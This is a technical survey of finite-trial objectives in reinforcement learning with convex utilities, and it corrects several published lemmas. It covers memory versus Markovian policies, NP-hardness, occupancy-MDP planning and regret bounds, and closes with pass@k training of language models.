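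Let π_H be an optimal deterministic policy with memory, and let π_M be a best Markovian policy. For a state s, a step t and an action a*, let q be the share of π_H's histories reaching s at step t after which it takes a*. Let p be the probability that π_M takes a* there. The second lemma says that the two choices have equal variance:

p(1 − p) = q(1 − q).

If π_H takes a* after some of these histories but not others, q lies strictly between 0 and 1. By the lemma, p does too, so π_M randomises.

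The third lemma turns this into bounds on the value gap. Let a*_t now be the action that π_H takes at step t, and define

D = E[Σ_t (Π_{j<t} π_M(a*_j | s_j)) (1 − π_M(a*_t | s_t))],

where the average is over the histories of π_H. The term for step t is the probability that π_M first departs from π_H's choice at that step, so D is the probability that it departs at all. The lemma then states

(F* − F_2) D ≤ V(π_M) ≤ (F* − F_min) D,

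where F_2 is the score of the best policy other than π_H and F_min is the score of the worst policy.

The hub example contradicts the second lemma. The agent with memory chooses room 1 in half of its histories, so q = ½, and the lemma requires a best Markovian policy to choose room 1 with probability p = ½. But every p from 0 to 1 gives the same value, 1.25, so a Markovian policy that always chooses the same room is also a best one.

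When the first door is biased, randomising lowers a memoryless agent's score. Suppose chance opens room 1 with probability 0.8. The agent with memory then chooses room 2 in 80% of episodes and still scores 1.5. A memoryless agent that chooses room 2 equally often avoids a repeat with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which gives J_1 = 1.34. A memoryless agent that always chooses room 2 avoids a repeat with probability 0.8 and scores 1.40, the best any Markovian policy can do. Its choice of room has no variance, whereas the lemma requires a variance of 0.16.

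The error is in the appendix, where the proof treats the best Markovian policy as the average of π_H over its histories. That average is the memoryless policy from the argument about J_∞. It has the same expected occupancy as π_H, but it need not be the best Markovian policy for J_1.

In fact some deterministic Markovian policy is always best among Markovian policies. Write J_1 as a sum over complete trajectories h = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …):

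J_1(π) = Σ_h F(d_h) μ(s_0) Π_t π_t(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t),

leaving out the final transition, which falls outside the trial. Take one state s and one step t. A trajectory is in only one state at step t, so the rule π_t(· | s) contributes at most one factor to its probability. If the designer holds every other rule fixed, J_1 is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum Σ_a π_t(a | s) c(a). She can move all the probability to the action with the largest c(a) without lowering J_1. Repeating this for every state and step leaves a deterministic policy that is at least as good as the one she started with.

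A memoryless agent that is unsure about its past should take the action that is best on average over the histories that could have led to its current state, so it does not need to randomise. Mutti and colleagues suggest that such an agent randomises "to make up for the uncertainty over the history", which is mistaken for Markovian policies. This mistake also undermines a corollary in the 2022 exploration paper, where they infer a strictly positive loss wherever any optimal Markovian policy is randomised. If "any" means "every" here, the condition never holds, because there is always a deterministic optimal Markovian policy.

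The bounds in the third lemma also need fixing. The definition of F_2 allows randomised policies, and some of these score arbitrarily close to F*, so the lower bound is zero. Restricting F_2 to deterministic policies that behave differently from π_H gives a useful bound. In the original hub, this bound is 0.125 bits and the true value gap is 0.25.

The upper bound can fail because F_min is an average over all random outcomes. Suppose half of all episodes take place in a corridor where the agent has no decisions to make, and the other half in the original hub. The best and worst policies then differ by 0.25 bits on average, and D is 1/4, so the bound is 0.0625, but the true value gap is 0.125. Replacing F* − F_min with the difference between the highest and lowest utility of any single episode makes the bound valid.

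The main theorem of the 2023 analysis still holds. Deterministic policies with memory are sufficient for J_1, but Markovian policies are not always sufficient, as the hub example shows. A Markovian policy can do as well as one with memory if, for each state and step, the same action is best after every history that can lead there. If the best action depends on the history, a Markovian policy will sometimes choose the wrong one, even if it randomises.

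### When a clock can replace memory

Randomising does help stationary policies, which have to use the same rule every time they return to a state. Change the hub so that the agent chooses the room on both visits. A stationary policy that picks room 1 with probability p visits both rooms with probability 2p(1 − p), so

J_1 = 1 + p(1 − p).

J_1 is 1 bit if the agent always picks the same room and reaches its maximum of 1.25 bits at p = ½. The agent now applies the same rule twice in one trajectory, so J_1 is quadratic in p and its maximum can lie between p = 0 and p = 1. A time-dependent policy can choose room 1 on the first visit and room 2 on the second, which scores 1.5 bits in every episode without randomness or memory.

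| Best policy of each kind | J_1, chance picks the first room | J_1, agent picks both rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, deterministic | 1.25 | 1 |
| Stationary, randomised | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Markovian (time-dependent) | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| History-dependent | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last column illustrates a general rule. If the starting state is fixed and transitions are deterministic, a deterministic policy with memory produces the same trajectory every time, so an agent can reproduce it by following a fixed list of actions indexed by step number. Memory can therefore improve on a step counter only if the starting state or the transitions are random.

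The example that opens the 2022 exploration paper doesn't require memory if moves always succeed. An agent starts between two rooms with just enough steps to tour both, returning to the middle in between. Mutti and colleagues describe an optimal Markovian strategy for J_∞ that picks a side at random on each visit to the middle. They say this strategy tours the left room twice, the right room twice or each room once with equal probability, but if each side is equally likely, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. They call deliberately visiting one room and then the other "inherently non-Markovian". However, the agent returns to the middle at a known step, so it can go left at the start and right at that step. Their own definition of a Markovian policy allows this because it permits a different rule at each step.

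*Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor* (2023) later repeats the point about memory in a weaker form that is easier to defend. It presents a learning algorithm for the state entropy of a single finite trajectory, and cites Mutti and colleagues for the claim that the current state can't hold all the information the agent needs. This is true of the hub in both versions, but in the second version the only missing information is the time.

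### What the experiments compare

For simplicity, the experiments in Mutti and colleagues' 2022 exploration paper compare the best policy with memory to the best stationary policy, so they don't test the broader Markovian class that the paper's theorems cover. Mutti and colleagues note that time-dependent policies give similar results "in stochastic environments", a qualification that matters for one of their two tests.

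That test is a simplified version of the two-room example, with three states and nine steps. The agent should leave the middle state on the side opposite the one it came from. The stationary policy picks a side at random, so it often fails to follow an optimal trajectory. The policy with memory always follows one, which suggests that the transitions are deterministic. If so, a time-dependent policy would do equally well from a fixed start, and the stationary policy's shortfall would show the benefit of knowing the time step. Mutti and colleagues point out that a history of length two is enough for an optimal score here.

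The other test, River Swim, is better evidence for memory. It has three states and ten steps, and the agent has difficulty getting from its starting state to the far end. Both policies reach the far end about equally often, but only the policy with memory then balances its visits to the earlier states. The crossing time varies between episodes, so the agent can't work out its past visits from the time step alone. Mutti and colleagues say that any memory window shorter than the whole episode would cause some loss in this environment. They don't show how much of the advantage a time-dependent policy without memory would recover.

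The 2023 tests can't separate these effects either, so they don't show how much of the single-trial policy's advantage comes from memory. Mutti and colleagues never include the best Markovian policy for J_1. They attribute the single-trial policy's perfect exploration score to its being deterministic, but that explains the score only if the transitions are deterministic too. In that case, knowing the time step would again be enough if the starting state is fixed.

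### A strict ordering in discounted problems

In 2025, Santos and colleagues proved that in some discounted problems a time-dependent policy beats every stationary one on J_1, and a history-dependent policy beats every time-dependent one.

The paper's example is an endless version of the hub. The agent starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. After each step in a room, it returns to the hub and chooses a room again. All moves succeed, so the starting room is the environment's only source of randomness. The utility is −d(1)² − d(2)², which rewards an even split between the rooms.

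Santos and colleagues compare the policies with the help of algebra software, but a change of variables gives the same ordering by hand. The agent is in a room at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the two rooms' discounted shares always add up to 1/(1 + γ). Let e_k be +1 if the agent is in room 1 at step 2k and −1 if it is in room 2. The difference between the shares is

Δ = (1 − γ) Σ_k γ^{2k} e_k,

and since x² + y² = ½[(x + y)² + (x − y)²],

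J_1 = −½[1/(1 + γ)² + E[Δ²]].

The agent should therefore minimize E[Δ²]. The best stationary policy is to toss a fair coin at every visit to the hub, which gives E[Δ²] = (1 − γ)²/(1 − γ⁴).

A time-dependent policy can avoid the noise of the coins by choosing room 2, room 1, room 2 and so on. This gives E[Δ²] = (1 − γ)²[1 + γ⁴/(1 + γ²)²], which is smaller than with the coins for every γ between 0 and 1. But no schedule can respond to the random starting room, which alone contributes (1 − γ)² to E[Δ²]. An agent that remembers the room it has just left can always choose the other one, which gives E[Δ²] = (1 − γ)²/(1 + γ²)². This is below the minimum for any schedule.

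| Policy, with γ = 0.9 | E[Δ²] | J_1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best stationary policy (fair coin) | 0.0291 | −0.1530 |
| Alternating on a fixed schedule | 0.0120 | −0.1445 |
| Limit for any time-dependent policy | 0.0100 | −0.1435 |
| Alternating from the starting room, with memory | 0.0031 | −0.1400 |

The fair coin is already optimal under J_∞, with a score of −0.1385, so a designer using that objective would have no reason to give the agent a clock or a memory.

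The three policies' J_1 scores differ only slightly here, and all approach −1/8 as γ approaches 1. This agrees with the long-run result that a stationary policy is enough for unichain problems. When γ is below 1, the starting room keeps a fixed share of the total weight, and only an agent that remembers where it started can compensate.

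## How hard is it to find the best single-trial policy?

A designer who wants the best policy for J_∞ can use standard optimisation software. In the discounted setting, her unknowns are the occupancies d(s, a) of the state-action pairs, and she solves

maximise F(d) subject to d(s, a) ≥ 0 and Σ_a d(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} P(s | s′, a) d(s′, a) for every s.

The equations require the time spent in each state to match the flow into it. They are linear and F is concave, so a solver can get arbitrarily close to the global maximum in polynomial time. Taxi, a small benchmark in which a driver collects and delivers a passenger, has 500 states and 6 actions, which gives 3,000 unknowns and 500 equations. This is a modest problem for current software. A finite horizon requires a separate set of unknowns for each step. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (2026)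 uses this form to replace a non-convex search over policies with a convex one.

But J_∞ can't be optimized with ordinary dynamic programming. Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* that a nonlinear utility invalidates the Bellman equations, which compute a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Under J_∞, the value of entering room A in one trial depends on how often the agent enters it in all the other trials that might have happened.

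With J_1, by contrast, each trial has its own score, so the planner can work backwards from the end, but only if the state includes enough of the past. The problem is hard because there can be very many of these enlarged states.

### The occupancy MDP

The 2023 experiments treated every history as a separate state. In their paper on planning, Santos and colleagues replace the history with a running occupancy, and call the result the occupancy MDP. Its states are pairs (s, o), where s is the current state and o is a vector with one entry for each state-action pair. The entries of o all start at zero. When the agent takes action a in state s at step t, the planner adds γ^t to the entry for (s, a) and leaves the others alone. The next state follows the original transition probabilities. The agent receives nothing until step H, when the trial ends and pays

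F(o(1 − γ)/(1 − γ^H)).

The fraction rescales the entries so that they add up to 1.

In the hub example from the previous section, chance picks the first room and the agent picks the second. Let γ = 0.9, and track only states, in the order hub, room 1, room 2. If chance picks room 1, the agent returns to the hub with o = (1, 0.9, 0). Choosing room 2 then gives a final vector of (1.81, 0.9, 0.729), which has an entropy of 1.47 bits after rescaling to sum to 1. Choosing room 1 again gives (1.81, 1.629, 0) and 1.00 bits. The agent therefore goes to room 2, and it needs only o and its current location to make this choice. It doesn't need a separate clock, because the entries of o add up to (1 − γ^t)/(1 − γ), which determines t.

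The current state and the running occupancy are always enough to choose the best action, because F depends only on the final occupancy. Santos and colleagues write that it is unclear whether their results carry over to the undiscounted case. This result does, with plain visit counts replacing o, because the argument doesn't depend on discounting.

Without discounting, there can be far fewer vectors of final state counts than sequences of states. With S states and T steps, there are S^T possible sequences but only C(T + S − 1, S − 1) possible count vectors, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

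| States | Steps | State sequences | Final count vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 729 | 28 |
| 3 | 20 | 3.5 billion | 231 |
| 10 | 20 | 10²⁰ | 10 million |
| 10 | 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 4.3 trillion |

The planner also needs the counts at earlier steps and the current state. With 3 states and 20 steps, there are at most 5,313 combinations, few enough for an ordinary computer to solve the problem exactly in well under a second.

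### Do discounted occupancies identify histories?

With discounting, tracking occupancies instead of full histories does little to reduce the number of states. The sequences A, B and B, A have the same counts, but their discounted occupancies are (1, γ) and (γ, 1). Santos and colleagues claim that different histories always have different discounted occupancies, so histories and states of the occupancy MDP match one to one.

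The claim is false for some discount factors. Suppose γ + γ² = 1, which gives γ ≈ 0.618, and actions a and b both leave the agent where it is. The sequence a, b, b adds 1 to the entry for a and γ + γ² = 1 to the entry for b. The sequence b, a, a also adds 1 to each. Two different histories therefore end in the same state with the same running occupancy.

The mistake is in a lemma about sums of exponentials. The lemma's proof differentiates an equation repeatedly, which is valid if the equation holds over an interval, but the paper applies the lemma to an equation that holds at a single point.

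The claim is still true for rational discount factors, including the 0.9 in the paper's experiments. If two different histories had the same running occupancy, γ would be a root of a polynomial with coefficients −1, 0 and 1. After dividing out any power of γ, the first and last coefficients would be 1 or −1, so the polynomial's only possible rational roots would be 1 and −1.

Planning requires only that histories with the same occupancy have the same value, so when two histories share an occupancy, nothing is lost and there is one fewer state to solve. If every history has a different occupancy, the occupancy MDP has exactly as many states as there are histories. Its advantage is then practical, because the agent stores a fixed-length vector and updates one entry per step.

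### Subset sum as a single trial

Counting states shows that one method is slow, but a faster one might exist. Santos and colleagues prove that finding the best single-trial policy is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for it would therefore give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and no one knows of such a method.

The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to a target k. For each number there is a state, and the agent moves through these states in order. In each one it chooses to include the number or skip it. The moves always succeed, so a deterministic policy picks out one subset, and its utility is

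F = −(sum of the included numbers − k)².

To write this as a function of the occupancy, the proof weights each "include" entry to cancel the discounting at that step. The sum is then linear in the occupancy, and F is concave. Some policy scores 0 if and only if a subset adds up to k, so any method for finding the best single-trial policy could also solve subset sum.

Take the numbers 3, 5 and 8 with a target of 7. The possible sums are 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13 and 16, so the best choice is 8, with a score of −1. Under J_∞ the problem is trivial. An agent that includes each number with probability 7/16 has an average sum of 16 × 7/16 = 7, so its J_∞ is 0. But no single trial ever produces 7, and the average squared error is

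(7/16)(9/16)(3² + 5² + 8²) ≈ 24.1.

J_1 is therefore −24.1. Including only the 8, with probability 7/8, also gives J_∞ = 0 but J_1 = −7, so the designer's loss again depends on which optimum the solver returns.

This example shows why the two objectives differ in difficulty. In a single trial, the agent has to include all of a number or none of it. Under J_∞, it can in effect include 7/16 of a number, and fractional versions of such puzzles are usually easy.

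Santos and colleagues describe their objective as strictly convex (strictly concave in the form used here), but it is constant between choices with the same sum, such as {8} and {3, 5}. The hardness result doesn't depend on strictness.

The proof is limited because subset sum is hard only when the numbers are very large. For small numbers, a table of reachable sums solves it quickly. The utilities in the hard cases are therefore extremely steep, unlike most goals designers have in mind.

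Maximising single-trial entropy is also NP-hard, but for a different reason. Suppose a building has S rooms, moves always succeed, and the agent has S steps from a fixed starting room. A trial reaches the maximum entropy, log₂ S, only if it visits every room exactly once. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-hard. If no such route exists, every trial must repeat a room and miss another, so its entropy is at least 2/S bits below the maximum. Even approximating the best achievable entropy to within less than 1/S bits is therefore NP-hard. The corresponding J_∞ problem remains a concave programme.

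### What hardness does not rule out

Both arguments use more states as the puzzle grows. A list of N numbers needs N + 1 states, and a building with S rooms needs S states. Neither argument applies if the number of states is fixed and only the horizon grows. With S fixed and no discounting, there are at most (T + 1)^(S−1) count vectors, which is polynomial in T, so dynamic programming over counts finds the best policy in polynomial time. This is practical for 3 states but much less so for 10, where 100 steps already allow 4.3 trillion final count vectors. If the utility depends on actions as well as states, the exponent grows with the number of state-action pairs.

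In discounted problems with few state-action pairs, rounding gives a similar result. Rounding the weight of each of the H steps to the nearest multiple of δ moves the final occupancy by at most Hδ/2. If F is L-Lipschitz, and the planner extends it to rounded occupancies with the same L, each trial's utility changes by at most LHδ/2. The best policy for the rounded problem is therefore within LHδ of optimal on the original problem. After rounding, many histories share an occupancy, and for a fixed number of state-action pairs the number of distinct occupancies grows only polynomially with H and 1/δ.

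Some large problems are easy too. In a unichain problem with long-run averages, some stationary policy maximises both J_∞ and J_1, so the concave programme also solves the single-trial problem. NP-hardness means that no efficient method can solve every problem unless P = NP, but a designer can't infer from it whether her own problem is difficult.

### The earlier proof through partial observation

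Mutti and colleagues had already argued that single-trial problems are NP-hard, with a longer argument that uses partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent receives signals but can't see the full state. To show that a problem is hard, one has to turn instances of a known hard problem into instances of it. The proof sketch in the main text of the 2023 paper instead turns a single-trial problem into a POMDP whose hidden state is the full history and whose signal is the current state. This shows that a POMDP solver could solve single-trial problems, but it doesn't show that single-trial problems are hard.

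The appendix states the reduction in the correct direction, starting from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical clauses, but the argument still has a gap. In these POMDPs, the hidden state is the agent's own history, so an agent that remembers its signals and actions knows it exactly. The proof uses a hardness result for agents without memory, whereas J_1 allows memory. To apply that result, the appendix again assumes that averaging the best policy with memory gives the best memoryless policy. The hub with a biased door is a counterexample to this assumption.

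The construction is also too large to write out in polynomial time. The proof has to fit the 3SAT instance into a POMDP with one hidden state for every possible history, so it adds dummy states. With 10 variables and 40 clauses, this increases the number of states from 4,000 to 10⁴⁰⁰.

The theorem's conclusion is still correct, since the subset-sum proof also works without discounting. The proof works for a utility that depends only on states if we give each number an "include" state and a "skip" state.

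### Planning one step at a time

A complete policy has to specify an action for every running occupancy that might occur, but an agent in a single trial encounters only one at each step. Mutti and colleagues therefore suggested planning during the trial with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures by simulation. Santos and colleagues built such a planner for the occupancy MDP.

At each real step, the planner starts a tree from the current state and running occupancy. It then repeats four operations:

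1. It moves down the tree, favouring actions that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, and samples the next state after each action.
2. When it reaches an untried action, it adds it to the tree.
3. From there, it simulates the rest of the trial with a simple policy, usually a random one, and computes F from the final occupancy.
4. It uses this score to update the average value and visit count of every action along the path.

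After a set number of repetitions, the agent takes the action that looks best, observes where it lands, and plans again.

As the number of repetitions grows, the planner's choices converge to an optimal policy for the trial cut off at H steps. This is consistent with NP-hardness because the planner may need exponentially many repetitions.

Santos and colleagues tested the planner with γ = 0.9 and 4,000 repetitions per step, and ran each setting 10 times. They compared it to a random policy and to the policy that maximises J_∞. Three problems were small illustrative examples with H = 100. The others were standard benchmarks with H = 200: FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice), Taxi, and MountainCar (rocking a weak car up a hill), which they divided into a 10 × 10 grid. Here are the average single-trial scores, with the signs changed so that higher is better.

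| Goal | Environment | Random | Best for J_∞ | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Small example | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Entropy | FrozenLake | −0.51 | −0.48 | −0.40 |
| Entropy | Taxi | −0.65 | −0.63 | −0.59 |
| Entropy | MountainCar | −0.72 | −0.70 | −0.61 |
| Imitation | Small example | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.002 |
| Imitation | FrozenLake | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Imitation | Taxi | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
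| Imitation | MountainCar | −0.18 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Worst of three costs | Small example | −1.23 | −1.17 | −1.07 |

Tree search had the best average in every row except imitation in Taxi, where it tied with the J_∞ policy. In the entropy tests on the three benchmarks, the J_∞ policy beat random actions by only 0.02 or 0.03, while tree search beat them by 0.06 to 0.11.

The tie has at least two possible explanations. The search may have been too shallow for an environment with 3,000 state-action pairs, or there may have been little room for improvement. Taxi episodes start from hundreds of different configurations, and the target is the expert's average occupancy over all of them, so no single trip can come close to it, however well the agent plans.

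The results are good evidence that planning for J_1 is feasible in problems far too large for a table of histories, but weaker evidence about the benefit of memory. Unlike the stationary J_∞ policy, the planner uses the step number and the history, and it optimises the right objective, J_1. A comparison with a time-dependent policy optimised for J_1 would have helped to separate these advantages. Discounting also makes the trials effectively shorter, so the tests provide little evidence about goals that depend on hundreds of steps.

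The planner also needs a simulator that it can restart from any point, which a robot in an unfamiliar building doesn't have. Santos and colleagues add that the running occupancy may become impractically large, since it has an entry for every state-action pair.

### Learning without knowing the transitions

If the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, it has to learn them by acting. Researchers often measure the cost of learning by regret, the total score that the agent loses over K episodes because it doesn't yet follow the best policy:

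R(K) = Σ_k (F* − J_1(π_k)),

where π_k is its policy in episode k. If regret grows like √K, the average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K.

Mutti and colleagues give a bound of this kind. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from visit counts, makes optimistic assumptions about actions it has rarely tried, and computes a new policy after each episode. They state that if F is known and there are A actions, regret over K episodes is, with high probability, at most of order T²S√(AK) times the range of possible scores. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is below the largest possible regret only after about T⁴S²A episodes, which is about 23,000 for 6 steps, 3 states and 2 actions.

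The bound assumes a planning oracle, a procedure that returns the exact best single-trial policy for any MDP the algorithm gives it. Finding that policy is the NP-hard problem, so the bound limits the number of episodes the agent needs but not the computation. If F is unknown, the bound also assumes that F is a weighted sum of known features of the history, and the bound grows steeply with the number of features.

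The proof also has a problem. It uses a theorem about yes-or-no feedback, in which the probability of a "yes" is σ(F) for the S-shaped logistic function σ. Because σ is nonlinear, the policy with the highest average σ(F) may not have the highest average F, just as a nonlinear utility can make J_1 differ from J_∞. For example, a guaranteed utility of 1 gives σ(F) = 0.73, while an even chance of 0 or 2.2 gives an average σ(F) of 0.70 despite its higher average utility of 1.1.

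When F is known, a more direct argument recovers the √K rate. After N visits to a state-action pair, the error in its estimated transition probabilities is roughly √(S/N). These errors change J_1 by at most their expected sum over a trial times the range of F, even if F depends on the whole history. Summing this bound over K episodes gives regret of order S√(ATK), again ignoring logarithms and the range of F. The argument requires an even stronger oracle, which optimises over all plausible transition probabilities as well as all policies.

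For J_∞, by contrast, a practical algorithm can achieve the √K rate. Moreno and colleagues give one that works when the transitions are unknown, even if the objective changes arbitrarily between episodes, provided that the agent sees each objective at the end of its episode. After each episode, the algorithm slightly adjusts the occupancy and computes the new policy directly from a formula. They cite the finite-trials critique but keep the expected-occupancy objective to stay comparable with earlier work. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies concave utilities in settings where features of states and actions replace a full table.

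### Solvers that shorten or learn the memory

Recent work on single-trial and related objectives mostly tries to make the agent's memory smaller. The simplest option, which Mutti and colleagues also suggested, is to remember only the last few steps. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) gives a guarantee for this. Its rewards depend on the set of visits a team makes and have diminishing returns, as when a second look at a room adds less than the first. If each agent remembers m steps, the best policy for the shortened problem achieves at least a fraction 1 − c_m of the best possible score. Here c_m, the "pre-window curvature", bounds the error from forgetting older visits. With 3 states, an agent that remembers two steps has at most 27 possible inputs at step 20, compared with 3.5 billion if it remembered every step. The guarantee is useful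 only if c_m is well below 1, and the computation still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

A neural network can also learn what to remember. In a simulated robot puck-pushing task, *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives every method a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the memory and the policy together to increase reward, instead of training the memory to predict future observations. It proves that the training converges and reports better results than prediction-based methods on several tasks with history-dependent rewards. J_1 fits this framework because its only reward arrives at the end and depends on the whole trial. But convergence doesn't guarantee the best policy, and the learned memory may discard counts that matter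 later.

*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies the occupancy MDP to objectives that include the risk of a bad trial as well as the average, and shows that the current state and the running occupancy are still enough to choose actions optimally.

*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an agent makes k attempts at a task and keeps only its best total reward. This agent also needs memory, but only of the best total so far and the reward collected in the current attempt. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard, but for any fixed margin of error, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a policy within that margin of the optimum.

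## What changes when several trials are judged together?

Some applications use only the combined result of several trials. A team may send a robot through a building ten times and make one map from all the footage, or run a language model eight times on a problem and keep any answer that works. In these cases, the goal is to maximize the n-trial objective J_n(π) = E[F(d̂_n)], where n is the number of trials the team pools.

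Mutti and colleagues give two other reasons for pooling a few trials. Pooling makes the feedback less noisy, and the agent updates its policy less often, which saves computation. Both reasons support training in batches, but they don't explain why someone would want the pooled record itself to be good.

Pooling also discards which trial each visit came from. Two workers who each split the day between two rooms leave the same pooled record as two workers who each spend the whole day in a different room, so both pairs score 1 bit on J_2. This suits a designer who wants data, but perhaps not a designer whose trials affect different people.

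### Two attempts at one question

Suppose the right answer to a question is equally likely to be A or B. The agent has two attempts, and one success is enough. Each attempt is a one-step trial, and the pooled record shows which answers the agent tried. The chance of success is ½ if the record contains one answer and 1 if it contains both, so

F(d) = ½·1[d(A) > 0] + ½·1[d(B) > 0],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This utility is concave, although it jumps at the edges.

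| How the agent makes its two attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Coordinated: one tries A, the other B | 1 |
| Independent, each with a fair coin | 3/4 |
| Identical and deterministic | 1/2 |

If each attempt independently chooses A with probability p, then J_2 = ½ + p(1 − p), which is largest when p = ½, a fair coin. J_1 is ½ for every policy, and J_∞ is 1 for every policy that sometimes tries each answer, so a designer using either of these objectives would have no reason to choose the fair coin in particular.

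Coordination helps because the unknown right answer is the same for both attempts. If it were redrawn at random for each attempt, every strategy would succeed with probability 3/4.

A close relative of this example appears in work by Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*. In their version, one of two options pays off with probability 0.75 and otherwise the other one does. With a single attempt, the agent should always choose the likelier option. With n independent attempts, its chance of success is

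0.75[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] + 0.25[1 − pⁿ],

where p is the probability of choosing the likelier option. Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 0.75 for two attempts, 0.63 for three and 0.57 for five. So the best policy depends on n, and it becomes more random as n grows. Nishimori and colleagues point out that uncertainty is essential here. If the agent knows which option pays, it should choose that one every time, however many attempts it has.

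### Trials that share information

Mutti and colleagues distinguish three ways to collect the n trials. In one, the agent runs them in sequence and remembers the earlier ones, so they can be treated as a single trial of nT steps. After every T steps, the agent jumps to a new starting state drawn from μ, whatever action it took. The occupancy of this long trial is the pooled record d̂_n, so J_n in the original problem equals J_1 in the new one. By the single-trial result, some deterministic history-dependent policy is therefore optimal. In the two-attempt example, that policy tries A first and B second.

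The jumps make the transition rule depend on the step number. Mutti and colleagues remove this dependence by copying the state space, which they count as nS states. But the copies have to record how far the agent is through the current trial, which takes T copies of each state, not n. A finite-horizon planner can use the time-dependent rule directly, without copying states.

Parallel trials whose workers communicate also reduce to one trial, whose state is the list of all n workers' states and whose action is the list of their actions. Each worker's state changes independently given its own action. A central policy that uses the whole list can be deterministic because it can send worker 1 to A and worker 2 to B even if both are in the same state. The drawback is that there are Sⁿ joint states and Aⁿ joint actions, so three states, two actions and five workers already give 243 joint states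 and 32 joint actions.

### Independent copies

The third arrangement runs n copies of one policy in parallel without communication. Here the best policy may have to randomise, even if it can use the full history of its own trial.

This happens because one rule can apply several times, here once in each copy, as it did when the stationary policy chose a room twice in the hub. J_n is then a polynomial of degree up to n in that rule's probabilities, and its maximum can occur at probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, as it does for ½ + p(1 − p).

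Mutti and colleagues use a graph of seven states to prove that randomisation can be necessary. The agent starts in state 0, between junctions 1 and 4. Junction 1 leads up to state 2 and down to state 3, and junction 4 likewise leads to states 5 and 6. Moves always succeed, the trial lasts seven steps, and the utility is entropy. A single copy of the agent doesn't have time to visit every state. If all the copies take the same branches, the pooled record misses the other branches no matter how many copies there are. The best policy therefore randomises between up and down when it reaches a junction from state 0.

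When transitions are deterministic and the start state is fixed, a deterministic policy produces the same trajectory in every trial. Its J_n equals its J_1, so the best deterministic policy for one trial is also the best deterministic policy for n trials. Mutti and colleagues state this result assuming only deterministic transitions, but it also requires a fixed start state.

A second graph, with five states, shows that this stops being true when moves can be random. The agent goes from state 0 to state 1 and then chooses up or down. Up always leads to state 2. Down leads to state 3 or state 4, each with probability α/2, and otherwise the move fails. For a single trial, up is best because the agent always visits three different states. With several copies and α close to 1, down is better because the copies can split between states 3 and 4.

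The gain is easy to compute for two copies as α approaches 1. The pooled entropy is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits if both copies end in the same state, and ⅓ of a bit higher if they end in different states.

| Rule in state 1 | J_2 (bits) |
|---|---|
| Both copies go up | 1.58 |
| Both copies go down | 1.75 |
| Each copy goes up with probability 1/3 | 1.81 |
| One goes up, the other down | 1.92 |

Randomness in the environment can therefore do part of the work of a randomised policy, but in this example not all of it.

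For deterministic transitions, Mutti and colleagues also bound how much the best policy for J_n can gain over the best deterministic one. The bound is of order LT√S and doesn't shrink with n, because part of the argument compares one trial with infinitely many. The actual gain need not shrink either. With the utility −‖d‖² in the two-answer problem, identical deterministic copies score −1 for every n, while copies that each choose by a fair coin flip score −(½ + 1/(2n)). The advantage of randomising is therefore zero for one trial and approaches ½ as n grows. However, the bound is as loose as the published upper bound on the designer's loss, because its proof reuses the same argument.

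The workers need to randomise because they all share the same policy. If each worker has its own policy, J_n is linear in any one worker's choices while the others stay fixed, so the designer can replace the policies one at a time with deterministic ones without lowering the score. In the two-attempt example, assigning each worker a role achieves the perfect score without communication. Communication helps only when a worker should react to what has happened in another trial.

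De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents*, build on the finite-trials objective in this way. They give each of m workers its own policy and train them all on the entropy of the pooled record. For expected occupancies, that entropy splits into two parts:

H(d̄) = (1/m) Σ_i H(d_i) + (1/m) Σ_i KL(d_i ‖ d̄),

where d_i is worker i's occupancy and d̄ is the average over workers. Identical workers make the second term zero. Workers who cover separate regions raise it to log m, so each can specialise while the team covers everything. *K-Myriad* (2026) applies the idea to agents that share part of a neural network. It compares a single generalist with teams of 10 and 50, and reports that larger teams develop more diverse policies.

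### Training language models for several attempts

The largest current use of several-trial objectives is in training language models on problems with checkable answers. The model generates k independent responses to a prompt, and pass@k is the probability that at least one is correct. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) explains that pass@k matches how people often use these models, which is to ask several times and look for a response that works.

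Pass@k fits the definition of J_n exactly. Treat each response as a trial that ends in success or failure, and let F(d) be 1 if the record contains any success and 0 otherwise. If a response succeeds with probability p, then

J_1 = p,  J_k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,  and J_∞ = 1 whenever p > 0.

J_∞ would be useless here because it gives a model that succeeds once in a million attempts the same score as one that always succeeds. Training averages J_k over prompts, so it pools attempts at the same problem but not across different problems.

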